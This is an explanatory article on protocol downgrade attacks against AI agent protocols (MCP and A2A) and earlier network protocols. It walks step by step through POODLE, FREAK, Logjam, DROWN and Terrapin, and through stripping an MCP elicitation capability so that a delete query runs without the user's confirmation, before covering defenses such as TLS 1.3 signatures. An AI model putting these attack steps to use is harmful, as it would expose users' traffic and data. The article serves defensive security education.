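# Protocol downgrade attacks on communication between AI agents

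## What a downgrade attack is, and how agents agree on a protocol

In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes while two programs are agreeing on how to communicate, so that they use an older or weaker method than they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a client and a server both support versions 1 and 2 of a protocol (a set of rules for the messages two programs send each other), and version 2 fixes a flaw in version 1. The client first sends a list of the versions it supports, "1, 2", and the server should answer "2". But an attacker who controls the network between them changes the list to "1". The server receives a valid request, identical to the one an old client would send, so it answers "1". The client accepts this because an old server would give the same answer. Both continue with version 1, and neither records an error.

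That exchange of offer and answer is called negotiation, and it can cover optional features as well as the version. Whoever changed the list is an on-path attacker, someone who can read, change, drop or inject messages between the two parties. The attacker could get the same result by discarding the client's first message. Many programs respond to a failed first attempt by retrying with an older version, which is called fallback. In that case the client itself offers "1", and every message that arrives is genuine. The attacker could also use stripping, which means removing a message, header, signature or option whose absence triggers weaker behaviour in the receiver. An intermediary is a gateway, proxy or registry that legitimately handles messages or metadata between the two parties. It can make every one of these changes too, whether through malice, a break-in or a stale configuration.

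Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, analysed fifteen published attacks on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and sorted the attackers' methods into modifying, dropping and injecting messages. A downgrade can work even when only one side offers the weak option. In one example, the client offers only strong algorithms, but the attacker changes the offer to list only a deliberately weak set. The server picks that set, and the attacker changes its answer to name a strong one. The client then accepts the server's weak key material without checking its strength. Alashwali and Rasmussen also count a move to a less preferred option that nobody has broken yet as a downgrade, and call the result "weakened security". Two of the fifteen attacks did only this. The rest broke secrecy, authentication or integrity, though Alashwali and Rasmussen assumed the worst case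 for attacks that nobody had implemented.

### Why old versions stay available

The attack in the small example works only if the server still accepts version 1. If the server refused it, the altered list would only cause a visible connection failure. Operators keep old versions anyway, because the programs at the two ends usually belong to different people who upgrade at different times. Dropping version 1 would cut off every customer who has not upgraded yet.

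Both of the main agent protocols are at that stage now. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents call tools, changed so much in its revision of 28 July 2026 that its specification labels that revision and later ones "modern" and everything up to 25 November 2025 "legacy". According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a modern-only client fails against a legacy server, a legacy client fails against a modern-only server, and only "dual-era" software, which supports both, connects to everything. Dual-era is the easy choice for a vendor with both legacy and modern customers. A client built with the TypeScript toolkit also still opens with the 2025 handshake if it has no version setting, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to the toolkit, *Protocol versions*.

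Agent2Agent (A2A), which one agent uses to delegate work to another, has a similar split between versions 0.3 and 1.0. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on a Google forum, warns that a 0.3 client cannot parse a 1.0 Agent Card, the JSON document that lists an agent's endpoints and abilities. The project's sample card, reproduced in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), therefore lists each way of reaching the agent twice, once for each version.

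A server has to answer requests from clients that really are old, and it needs a cryptographic check to distinguish those requests from ones that an attacker has made to look old.

### The cryptographic tools

Every https address uses the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a TLS version and algorithms, the server presents a certificate (a document in which an outside authority vouches for the server's public key), and the two ends derive secret keys. TLS then encrypts the traffic and adds a check to each piece, so an on-path attacker can cut the connection but cannot read the contents or change them undetected. This protection covers only the traffic between the two ends of a TLS connection. If a proxy splits the connection into two, the client encrypts its messages for the proxy, which handles them unencrypted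 before encrypting them again for the server.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody can find two inputs that share one. But a hash involves no secret, so an attacker who edits a message can compute a new hash to go with it. If two parties already share a secret key, they can prevent this with a message authentication code (MAC), which mixes in the key so that nobody without it can produce the right code for an edited message. With a digital signature, the author signs with a private key and anybody can check the result with the matching public key, so signatures suit documents that strangers will read, such as an Agent Card.

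To protect a negotiation, both parties keep a transcript, the ordered record of all handshake messages. Each hashes its own copy and sends a MAC over the result:

tag = MAC(k, H(m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ … ‖ mₙ))

Here m₁ to mₙ are the messages in order, ‖ joins them end to end, H is the hash function and k is a key produced by the handshake. In the small example, the client's transcript begins with "1, 2" and the server's begins with "1". The hashes differ, so the tags don't match and both sides abandon the connection.

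This works only while k stays secret and H resists forgery. In the example that Alashwali and Rasmussen describe, the weak algorithms let the attacker compute the keys during the handshake and forge the tags, so the downgrade defeats the check that should have exposed it. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 hashed their transcripts with MD5 and SHA-1, for which attackers can construct collisions (different inputs with the same hash). If version 1 of a protocol has no transcript check, an attacker who forces version 1 removes the check along with everything else that version 2 added.

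### MCP: an agent calls tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to outside tools and data, such as a search index, a calendar or a company database. The application, or host, runs one or more clients, which send requests to the servers that expose the tools. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The foundation's board decides on money and membership and leaves technical direction to the project. According to the project's governance page, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say, with six core maintainers below them, and all of them hold their seats as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. MCP is very widely used, with close to half a billion monthly downloads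 of its main development kits, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention in which each request is a small JSON object with a method and its parameters. Without its routine web headers, a call to a flight-search tool looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
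Mcp-Name: find_flights
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_flights",
    "arguments": { "from": "LIS", "to": "OSL" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The version appears twice, in a header and in the `_meta` block, which also lists the client's capabilities. This client declares one, elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question partway through a task. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to include the version and the capability list, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. A client can get the server's own lists of versions and capabilities by sending a `server/discover` request. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*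 (2026) requires servers to support this request, but clients don't have to send it.

Legacy versions of MCP settled all of this once, in an opening handshake named `initialize`, but modern versions have no handshake. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that it was removed for scale, since a server can now run across many machines without keeping a record of each session. The removal also affects downgrades, because each request is now its own small negotiation and MCP has no handshake transcript over which the two ends could compute a MAC.

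### A2A: an agent delegates to another agent

A2A connects an agent to another agent, often one that a different company built. Ghumare distinguishes it from MCP by what the caller can see. An A2A client sees the other agent's Agent Card, a task with an identifier, and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. One system may well use both protocols, accepting a job over A2A and calling tools over MCP to do it.

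Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, whose *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its phone operating system to the agents inside apps. Companies have had more formal control over A2A than over MCP. Before the move, A2A's governance page listed a steering committee of eight seats, all held by companies, including Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce and SAP.

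A client normally starts by fetching the Agent Card from a fixed address on the agent's domain, though it can also get one from a registry or from its own configuration. A shortened card might read:

```
{
  "name": "Route planner",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "capabilities": { "pushNotifications": false, "streaming": true },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://routes.example/a2a",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC" },
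    { "url": "https://routes.example/a2a",
      "protocolVersion": "0.3", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC" }
  ]
}
```

The protocol versions sit inside `supportedInterfaces`, in the agent's order of preference. The `version` near the top is the release number of the agent itself and plays no part in negotiation. Having picked an interface, the client posts its request:

```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
A2A-Version: 1.0

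{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": { "message": {
    "messageId": "m-41",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Plan a drive from Lisbon to Porto without tolls" } ]
  } }
}
```

An A2A negotiation therefore consists of a published document, which a client or registry can store, and a header on each request. The two may travel by different routes and at different times.

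### What an attacker can downgrade

The obvious target is the protocol version, which fixes the format of the messages and the rules that come with them. For example, the 2026-07-28 revision of MCP requires clients to check which login server issued an authorisation code before they redeem it. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, this prevents one login server from passing for another. If a client and server drop back to 2025-11-25, they are working under a specification without that rule. A library might keep the check regardless of the version in the message, so how much a downgrade weakens security depends partly on the code.

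An attacker can also leave the version alone and remove an optional capability, such as the elicitation entry in the MCP request above. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the same post, wants the company's tools to use elicitation to get the user's confirmation before they run a query that deletes data. If an attacker removes the entry in transit, a server that requires confirmation must return an error, but one that treats confirmation as optional would run the query without asking. Both sides would still be using the newest version, so a log that recorded only version numbers would not reveal the removal.

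The security of the underlying channel is a separate matter. TLS has its own versions and algorithms, and an attacker may weaken those or get the two ends to do without TLS altogether. Alashwali and Rasmussen treat these as different targets, "algorithm" and "layer", but both leave a protocol that runs on top of TLS with a weaker channel. The MCP or A2A messages can look the same whether TLS is strong, weak or absent. A weak channel makes the other downgrades much easier, because any on-path attacker can then edit the version header and the capability list as ordinary text. When TLS is sound, an attacker can edit them only at one end of the TLS connection, which may be a gateway. MCP servers that run as a local process and exchange messages with the client over standard input and output have no TLS connection. An attacker on the network has nothing to edit there, but a program wrapped around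 the server process could edit the messages.

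## How earlier network protocols were downgraded

Netscape designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which later became TLS, in the 1990s. United States law restricted the export of strong cryptography at the time, so SSL included "export" algorithms with short keys alongside the full-strength ones. Servers kept accepting the export algorithms long after the restrictions ended. In 1996, 2015 and 2016, researchers published attacks that used these algorithms.

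### SSL 2.0: an offer that anyone could edit

An SSL 2.0 connection opens with hello messages, in which the client lists the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms that work together, such as one for encryption and one for message authentication. The two ends share no keys yet, so the list travels in the clear. Wagner and Schneier (1996), in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol*, described what an on-path attacker could do:

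1. The client sends a list that contains both strong suites and 40-bit export suites.
2. The attacker deletes the strong suites.
3. The server chooses an export suite, because the list contains nothing better.
4. Both ends encrypt with a 40-bit key. The attacker records the traffic and tries keys until one works.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Many attackers in the 1990s could not try them all during a live connection, but an attacker who had recorded the connection could take as long as necessary. Nothing later in the SSL 2.0 handshake confirmed the list of cipher suites, so against an active attacker the protocol was only as strong as the weakest suite that both ends had enabled. Wagner and Schneier called this "least common denominator" security.

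SSL 3.0 added a closing "finished" message with a MAC over the handshake, so that editing the list of cipher suites would cause a mismatch. But Wagner and Schneier found that the MAC did not cover the "change cipher spec" message, which tells the other end to switch protection on. If the chosen suite authenticated data without encrypting it, an attacker could delete that message in both directions, strip the MACs from the later traffic and alter the data. Netscape's reference code for SSL 3.0 lacked the check that would have prevented this, and a developer added it after learning of the attack.

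The second omission was in the server's signature. In some suites the server signed a temporary public key, but the signature did not cover the name of the key's algorithm. An attacker could make the server sign a key for one algorithm and present it to a client that expected a key for another. If the client did not check the format carefully, it would encrypt its secret in a way the attacker could easily undo. To prevent such gaps, Wagner and Schneier proposed the "Horton principle", which is to "authenticate what was meant, not what was said". TLS signatures kept a similar gap, which Logjam exploited in 2015.

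### STARTTLS and HTTPS: deleting the offer of encryption

Mail servers pass messages to each other over SMTP, a protocol that began without any encryption. An extension from 1999, STARTTLS, lets a server offer it. When another server connects, the receiving server lists its features:

```
250-mail.example
250-SIZE 35882577
250-STARTTLS
250 8BITMIME
```

A sending server that finds STARTTLS in the receiving server's list of extensions asks to use it, and the two begin a TLS handshake. If an attacker deletes the STARTTLS line, the list is still valid and looks like it came from a server that cannot encrypt. A sender that treats encryption as optional then delivers the message in plaintext rather than not at all. The attacker does not have to break a cipher or forge a MAC, because the TLS handshake, which contains all the integrity checks, never starts.

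The same method works on the web. In 2009 Moxie Marlinspike released sslstrip, a tool that exploited the way people reach secure sites. When a user typed "bank.example", the browser first sent an unencrypted http request, and the bank's server redirected it to https. An attacker on the path could intercept the first request, fetch the pages over https, and pass them to the browser with every https link changed to http. The bank's server had an ordinary TLS connection and the browser had what looked like an ordinary unencrypted site, so the only sign of the attack was the missing padlock, which the user had to notice.

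In both cases, the client treats silence as evidence that the server does not support encryption. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) reports that many email server operators enabled every protocol version and cipher suite they could, because they assumed that even obsolete encryption was better than the plaintext SMTP would otherwise fall back to. Those settings later put web traffic at risk too.

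### POODLE: dropping packets until the browser retries

By 2014 browsers and servers supported TLS 1.2, and a check at the end of the handshake would have detected an attacker who edited the version in the client's hello message. But some faulty servers dropped the connection when a client offered a version newer than they knew, instead of answering with an older one. To reach these servers, many clients responded to a failed TLS 1.2 handshake by trying TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this fallback the "downgrade dance".

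The client could not tell whether a handshake had failed because of a faulty server, a faulty network or an attacker. So the attacker only had to block each handshake until the client offered SSL 3.0, then let that handshake through. Because every message in it was genuine, the transcripts matched and the closing check passed.

SSL 3.0 had no safe cipher suite left. It offered either RC4, a cipher that gradually leaks a secret sent over many connections, or a block cipher in a mode called CBC. A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, here 16 bytes. In CBC mode the receiver recovers each block of plaintext like this:

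Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the encrypted block, Cᵢ₋₁ is the one before it, D is decryption with the connection's key, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which compares two values bit by bit. The sender fills the last block with padding, whose final byte gives the number of padding bytes before it. If the padding takes up a whole block, the final byte must be 15, but the other fifteen bytes can be anything. SSL 3.0's MAC doesn't cover the padding, so a receiver can't tell whether someone has replaced it.

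Möller and colleagues used this to steal a login cookie, the value that a browser sends with each request to show that its user has logged in:

1. The attacker gets the victim's browser to run a script, for instance on an unrelated web page. The script sends requests to the target site, and the browser attaches the cookie to each.
2. The script adjusts the length of the request so that padding fills the last block, Cₙ, and the first unknown byte of the cookie is the last byte of an earlier block, Cᵢ.
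3. The attacker intercepts the encrypted request and replaces Cₙ with a copy of Cᵢ.
4. The server decrypts the last block as D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁. If the final byte happens to be 15, the server removes the block as padding and accepts the request. Otherwise it almost certainly rejects the request, and the attacker tries again with a new one.
5. When the server accepts, the attacker calculates the cookie byte as 15 ⊕ (last byte of Cₙ₋₁) ⊕ (last byte of Cᵢ₋₁).

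Suppose the server accepts a request in which those two encrypted bytes are 90 and 52. Then 15 ⊕ 90 ⊕ 52 = 97, which is the code for the letter "a".

A byte has 256 possible values, so on average one request in 256 succeeds. The attacker then makes the path one byte shorter and the body one byte longer, which moves the next unknown byte to the end of a block. A 16-byte cookie therefore takes about 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests, plus at most 16 more to find out how long it is. With the cookie, the attacker can act as the user without learning the password or the connection's key.

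The transcript check could not detect this downgrade, because it covers only one handshake at a time. The evidence was in the earlier failed handshakes, which the client did not report to the server. Möller and colleagues recommended that clients mark each retry with a signal, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, so that an updated server could refuse it.

### FREAK: a weak key that the client never requested

The FREAK attack made export suites a problem again in March 2015. Modern browsers no longer offered them, but many servers still accepted them. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the attack while testing popular TLS implementations for errors in how they handle the order of messages, and described it in *A Messy State of the Union*. FREAK involved RSA, a public-key method in which the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor the product can decrypt whatever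 a client encrypts with the key. Export rules had limited these products to 512 bits.

The client asks for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA. The server sends a 512-bit key with a valid signature. A correct client would reject a type of key it had not requested, but many clients accepted it (Virus Bulletin, 2015). The client then encrypts its secret with the 512-bit key. An attacker who has factored the key can decrypt the secret, derive the session keys from it, and then read and change the traffic.

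Factoring a key takes too long to do while a client waits, but an attacker could do it in advance because web servers usually generated one export key when they started and reused it until the next restart, which might be a long time later. One factorisation therefore exposed every vulnerable client's connection to that server before the restart. Researchers factored the export key of the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin, and could inject content into the site. Press reports put the work at about seven hours per site. University of Michigan scans, reported by Matthew Green in *Attack of the week* (2015), found that 36.7% of 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates supported export RSA. By August 2016, the share had fallen to single digits, according to Threatpost (2016).

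Fixing the bug that made a client accept a weak key protected it from FREAK. Logjam, published two months later, worked even against clients that followed the TLS specification.

### Logjam: forging the check that should have caught it

Logjam attacks Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a public channel. They share a large prime p and a number g. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p, the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p. The client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p, and they derive the session keys from it. An eavesdropper sees the two values sent but would have to work out a or b from them, which is the discrete logarithm problem. Solving this problem is infeasible when p is large enough, but the export version of Diffie-Hellman, DHE_EXPORT, limited p to 512 bits.

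Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe the attack, which they first published in 2015:

1. The client offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman, DHE. The attacker changes the offer to DHE_EXPORT.
2. The server answers that it has chosen DHE_EXPORT. It also sends a 512-bit p, g and gᵇ, signed with the long-term key from its certificate.
3. The attacker changes the server's choice to DHE and forwards the signed values untouched. The signature is valid, and ordinary and export Diffie-Hellman messages have the same format, so the client accepts the short prime as the server's choice.
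4. The client replies with gᵃ.
5. The attacker computes b from gᵇ, then gᵃᵇ, and from that the keys of the connection.
6. The attacker forges the closing message to the client and takes over the connection.

The MAC in the closing message should expose this editing, because the two transcripts differ by step 4. The client's transcript shows that DHE was offered and chosen, while the server's shows DHE_EXPORT for both. The attacker therefore cannot forward the closing messages unchanged.

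To replace a tag, the attacker needs the transcript and the key. The attacker has both versions of the transcript, since the messages crossed the network unencrypted and the attacker made the changes. The key is derived from gᵃᵇ and the two random numbers in the hello messages. The random numbers are public, so the key is secret only as long as gᵃᵇ is. Once the attacker has computed b, it can compute gᵃᵇ and then the key. It can then send each side a correct MAC over that side's version of the transcript, which is the tag that side expects. The hash function and the MAC both work as designed, and stronger ones would have made no difference, because the key came from the exchange that the attacker had weakened.

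The attacker could not break the server's long-term signing key, but the signature made with it covered only the random numbers, p, g and gᵇ, and left out the name of the cipher suite. If it had included the name, the client would have seen "DHE_EXPORT" in step 3 and stopped. TLS also protected a complete record of the handshake, but with a weak key that the attacker could break.

Speed mattered more than in FREAK, because a server may choose a new b for each connection. The best method for discrete logarithms has a long first stage that depends only on p, and a short second stage for each gᵇ. Adrian and colleagues ran the first stage for the two most common 512-bit primes. Each took seven days, with 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores used for part of the work. After that, breaking a single key took a median of 70 seconds. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the first stage to about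 two days.

Some clients gave up in less than seventy seconds, but command-line tools such as curl and git had long time limits or none. The attacker could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it TLS warnings, which restarted its timer and were otherwise ignored. Some servers reused b, for two hours in one Microsoft product, so an attacker could compute it from one connection and use it on the next. To save time, some browsers also sent their first request before the server's final handshake message arrived. An attacker could record that request and decrypt it later, even if the client had given up by then.

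Logjam affected 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, and 3.4% of all HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates. The two primes covered 92.3% of the vulnerable popular sites. Adrian and colleagues estimated that 118 of the popular sites would use a 512-bit prime in a typical undisturbed connection, compared with 45,100 under active attack, so nearly all of the exposure came from the downgrade. An operator who looked only at normal traffic would therefore have seen almost no sign that the weak option was still available.

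### DROWN: an old version endangers the new one

In the DROWN attack, the browser and the server complete a normal TLS 1.2 connection. The attacker records it without altering it and later decrypts it with the help of any server that still accepts SSL 2.0 and has the same RSA key.

In the connections that DROWN attacks, the client chooses a secret, adds padding in a fixed format and encrypts the result with the server's RSA key. An attacker can multiply the encrypted plaintext by a chosen factor without knowing the plaintext. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this can reveal the secret. The attacker sends many altered copies of the ciphertext to the server and observes which ones decrypt to correctly formatted padding. Each valid copy narrows down the original plaintext. As a countermeasure, servers began to continue with a random secret when the padding was wrong, so that their responses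 looked the same either way.

Aviram and colleagues found that SSL 2.0 made the two cases distinguishable again:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections that use RSA in this way.
2. The attacker opens an SSL 2.0 connection to a server with the same key, chooses an export suite and submits an altered copy of a recorded secret.
3. An SSL 2.0 server answers immediately with an encrypted message, before the client has proved that it knows the secret. In export mode only 40 bits of the key are secret, so the attacker can find the key by trying all the possibilities.
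4. The attacker submits the same copy again. If the new answer decrypts with the same key, the padding was correct. If not, the server has used a different random secret each time, and the padding was wrong.
5. After about 40,000 connections and 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions, the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded connections.

The full computation took under eight hours on rented Amazon machines and cost $440. Decrypting one connection in a thousand may be enough, since it can contain a password or a login cookie. Aviram and colleagues also found bugs in OpenSSL, the most common TLS library, that allowed a faster version to run in under a minute on one processor core. That is fast enough to interfere with a live connection, so an attacker could also perform a true downgrade by making a modern browser use RSA key exchange with a server that preferred a safer method.

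In early 2016, 17% of HTTPS servers still supported SSL 2.0, but 33%, or about 11.5 million, were vulnerable. The difference came from shared keys. A company might disable SSL 2.0 on its web server but leave it enabled on a mail server with the same RSA key, and an attacker could then use the mail server to decrypt the web traffic. On the main port for mail delivery, 28% of servers supported SSL 2.0. According to slides by Aviram and colleagues, people had commonly thought it was fine to keep the protocol enabled, especially for email. Another OpenSSL bug exposed some operators who had explicitly disabled SSL 2.0 suites, because clients could still choose them.

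Wagner and Schneier expected one of their concerns about mixing versions to become irrelevant "when servers stop accepting SSL 2.0 connections". Twenty years later, about six million HTTPS servers still accepted them. Most browsers already refused SSL 2.0, but this didn't protect their users because the attack did not require the browser to use it.

### Terrapin: deleting the first message after the handshake

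Administrators use the Secure Shell protocol (SSH) to log in to servers and control them. An SSH handshake begins with lists of algorithms, which travel in the clear. The server later signs a hash of selected parts of the handshake with its long-term key:

H = HASH(V_C ‖ V_S ‖ I_C ‖ I_S ‖ K_S ‖ X ‖ K)

V_C and V_S are the client's and server's version announcements, I_C and I_S are their lists of algorithms, K_S is the server's public key, X holds the key exchange values, and K is the shared secret. If an attacker edits either list, H changes and the signature no longer matches. SSH thus avoids the errors behind the SSL 2.0 attack and Logjam. But H doesn't cover every message. During the handshake, an attacker can insert an IGNORE message, which the receiver must accept at any time and discard, without changing H.

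That seems harmless, but each side counts the messages it sends and receives. Once encryption starts, the count becomes part of the integrity check on each message, so a missing message causes a mismatch. SSH doesn't reset the counts when encryption starts. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) combined these two facts. The table below uses numbers from a worked example in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026).

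| Event | Server's count of messages sent | Client's count of messages received |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the handshake | 2 | 2 |
| The attacker sends the client an IGNORE message | 2 | 3 |
| The server sends NEWKEYS, which starts encryption | 3 | 4 |
| The server sends its first encrypted message, and the attacker deletes it | 4 | 4 |

The counts now agree. The server protects its next message with the number 4 and the client checks it with the same number, so neither detects that a message is missing. The attacker can delete more messages from the start of the encrypted stream by inserting one IGNORE message for each. The attacker never learns a key and needs to know only the length of each message to delete.

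For most of SSH's history, a connection could not continue without its first encrypted messages, so deleting them would only have stalled it. A later addition to the protocol lets each side announce optional features in a message called EXTINFO, directly after encryption starts, and an attacker can benefit from deleting that message. If EXTINFO does not arrive, the receiver treats the other side as having no such features, much as an MCP server does when a capability is missing from a request. A client then has to find out by trial and error which newer signature algorithms the server accepts for logins, which can lead to a weaker signature. Without the message, OpenSSH 9.5, then new, also left off its protection against an attack that infers what a user types from the timing of the keystrokes.

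These losses are modest compared with those from Logjam or DROWN, since the session stays encrypted. Bäumer and colleagues found a worse problem in AsyncSSH, a Python SSH library. Further bugs there let an attacker with an account on the same server log the victim into the attacker's account and then read everything the victim typed.

Terrapin's success also depends on the encryption mode. The attack always works against ChaCha20-Poly1305, which uses the message count directly. Against an older mode, CBC with encrypt-then-MAC, the deletion garbles the next message, and the attack succeeds only if the receiver happens to ignore the damage. In tests, its success rate against this mode ranged from 0.03% with OpenSSH to 84% with the PuTTY client. The attack fails against AES-GCM, which keeps a separate counter that the attacker cannot influence. In October 2023, 71.6% of about 15 million SSH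 servers on the internet supported at least one vulnerable mode, and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

Cryptographers had published security proofs for SSH's encrypted channel, including its vulnerable modes. According to Bäumer and colleagues, those proofs assumed that both counts start at zero, which is not true of SSH. Schwenk and colleagues have since built a model in which the attacker can set the counts. They proved AES-GCM secure in it, even when the attacker can choose the messages the sender encrypts. ChaCha20-Poly1305 and all the encrypt-then-MAC modes fail against the weakest attacker they considered, who sees only encrypted traffic.

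### Five design errors

Most of these attacks needed more than one weakness. Terrapin, for example, required both a gap in the signed record and a receiver that took a missing message to mean that the other side did not support a feature. The table lists each attack under the error that let interference weaken protection.

| Design error | What the attacker does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated offer | Edits the list of options | SSL 2.0 cipher list |
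| Silence read as "unsupported" | Deletes the offer of a feature | STARTTLS and HTTPS stripping, Terrapin |
| Fallback on failure | Blocks connections until the client tries an old version | POODLE |
| A check keyed by the weak option | Breaks the weak key, then forges the check | FREAK, Logjam |
| Credentials shared across versions | Uses the old version to decrypt traffic sent over the new one | DROWN |

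## How network protocols learned to protect negotiation

The attack on SSL 2.0 worked because nothing later in the handshake confirmed the client's list of cipher suites. SSL 3.0 added a confirmation. Later protocols extended it to more messages, protected it with stronger keys, and added other methods for cases that no handshake check can cover.

### SSL 3.0 to TLS 1.2: a check at the end

The MAC in SSL 3.0's "finished" message uses the key the two ends have just agreed on, so they need no secret shared in advance. TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 kept this design.

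The weakness is that the key protecting the transcript comes from the exchange that the attacker may have weakened, which is how Logjam defeated the check. A signature made with a long-term key avoids this, but only if it covers the right messages. Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016), in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, illustrate the problem with a small protocol in which A and B choose a Diffie-Hellman group (the prime and the number g that they will share):

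1. A offers two groups, one strong and one weak.
2. The attacker deletes the strong group from the offer.
3. B chooses the weak group and sends its public value.
4. A and B each sign the chosen group and both public values.
5. The attacker solves the discrete logarithm in the weak group and computes the session keys.

Both signatures are genuine, and A sees a group that it did offer, but neither signature covers A's original list. To fix this, A should sign its list, and B should sign both the list it received and its choice.

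Bhargavan and colleagues found a similar omission in ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted phone calls. The two callers compare a short string computed from most of the handshake, but the calculation left out version negotiation. An attacker could move both callers to an older version and the strings would still match.

For TLS 1.0 to 1.2, they concluded that a client is reliably protected only if it refuses every weak group and algorithm itself or knows that the server never uses its long-term key with a weak one. Few clients can know that about an unfamiliar server.

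### TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV: marking a retry

The closing check did not detect POODLE because the only evidence of interference was in earlier, failed handshakes. Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, specified a way for the client to pass that evidence to the server. A client that retries with an older version adds an extra entry, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, to its list of cipher suites. The entry has a number like any other suite, but it does not represent any algorithms, and a server can never select it. Old servers ignore suites they don't recognise, so the extra entry does not affect them.

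Suppose a client and a server both support TLS 1.2 and everything older:

1. The client offers TLS 1.2, and the attacker drops the message.
2. The client retries with TLS 1.1 and includes the signal.
3. The server compares 1.1 with its own highest version, 1.2. Since it supports something newer, it ends the handshake with an alert named `inappropriate_fallback`.
4. If the attacker drops the alert and the client tries TLS 1.0 or SSL 3.0, the signal is there again and the server refuses again.

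The attacker can prevent a connection but can't force a weak one. A server whose highest version is 1.1 continues as usual. If the attacker deleted the signal, the client's hello message would change and the finished messages would not match.

The alert doesn't prove that anyone attacked, because a lost packet can also cause a retry. Moeller and Langley therefore advise a client that was only working around network trouble to try again with its highest version. They also advise operators of server clusters to update the software on every machine with the new version switched off before switching it on anywhere. Otherwise, while some machines support the new version and others still crash on it, a client may fail on an old machine, retry, and reach a new machine that refuses the retry.

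The signal helps only if both ends implement it, and the specification recommends but does not require sending it. Moeller and Langley accept that a client might omit it when a new version is being introduced and a failed connection seems worse than an older protocol. The signal also has the same weakness as the finished message. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, an attacker who blocks the newest version and then breaks the older handshake can still succeed, even when both ends implement the signal. Moeller and Langley called the signal "not a suitable substitute for proper TLS version negotiation".

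### TLS 1.3: signing the whole negotiation

TLS 1.3 removed most of the need for retries and put the negotiation under the server's long-term signature. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the current specification, a July 2026 revision that keeps the version number. A connection in which the server authenticates with a certificate goes like this:

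1. The client sends its hello message. The old version field always contains the number for TLS 1.2. The real offer is in an extension, `supported_versions`, which lists versions in order of preference, for example "1.3, 1.2". The message also contains the cipher suites and usually a Diffie-Hellman value.
2. The server picks a version from the list, ignoring any it doesn't know, and replies with its choices and its own Diffie-Hellman value. Both ends derive keys and encrypt the rest of the handshake.
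3. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the transcript so far.
4. Each side sends a finished message with a MAC over the transcript, which now includes the signature.

An older server ignores the unrecognized extension, reads "TLS 1.2" in the old field and answers normally. This prevents the dropped connections that unknown version numbers used to cause on some servers. Some faulty servers still fail on unrecognized extensions, but Rescorla recommends against reconnecting with an older version to accommodate them, because doing so is vulnerable to downgrade attacks.

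The signature in step 3 is

signature = Sign(sk, 64 spaces ‖ "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" ‖ 0 ‖ H(m₁ ‖ … ‖ mₙ))

where sk is the server's private key, 0 is a single zero byte, and m₁ to mₙ are all the handshake messages from the client's hello to the server's certificate. The text label prevents anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as this one. The spaces block an attack on earlier versions, in which the client could choose the first 32 bytes of what the server signed.

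With this signature, Logjam's edits would fail. The server would sign a transcript containing the altered offer, and the client would check the signature against the offer it had sent. Even after breaking the session key, the attacker could not forge a replacement signature without the server's long-term key.

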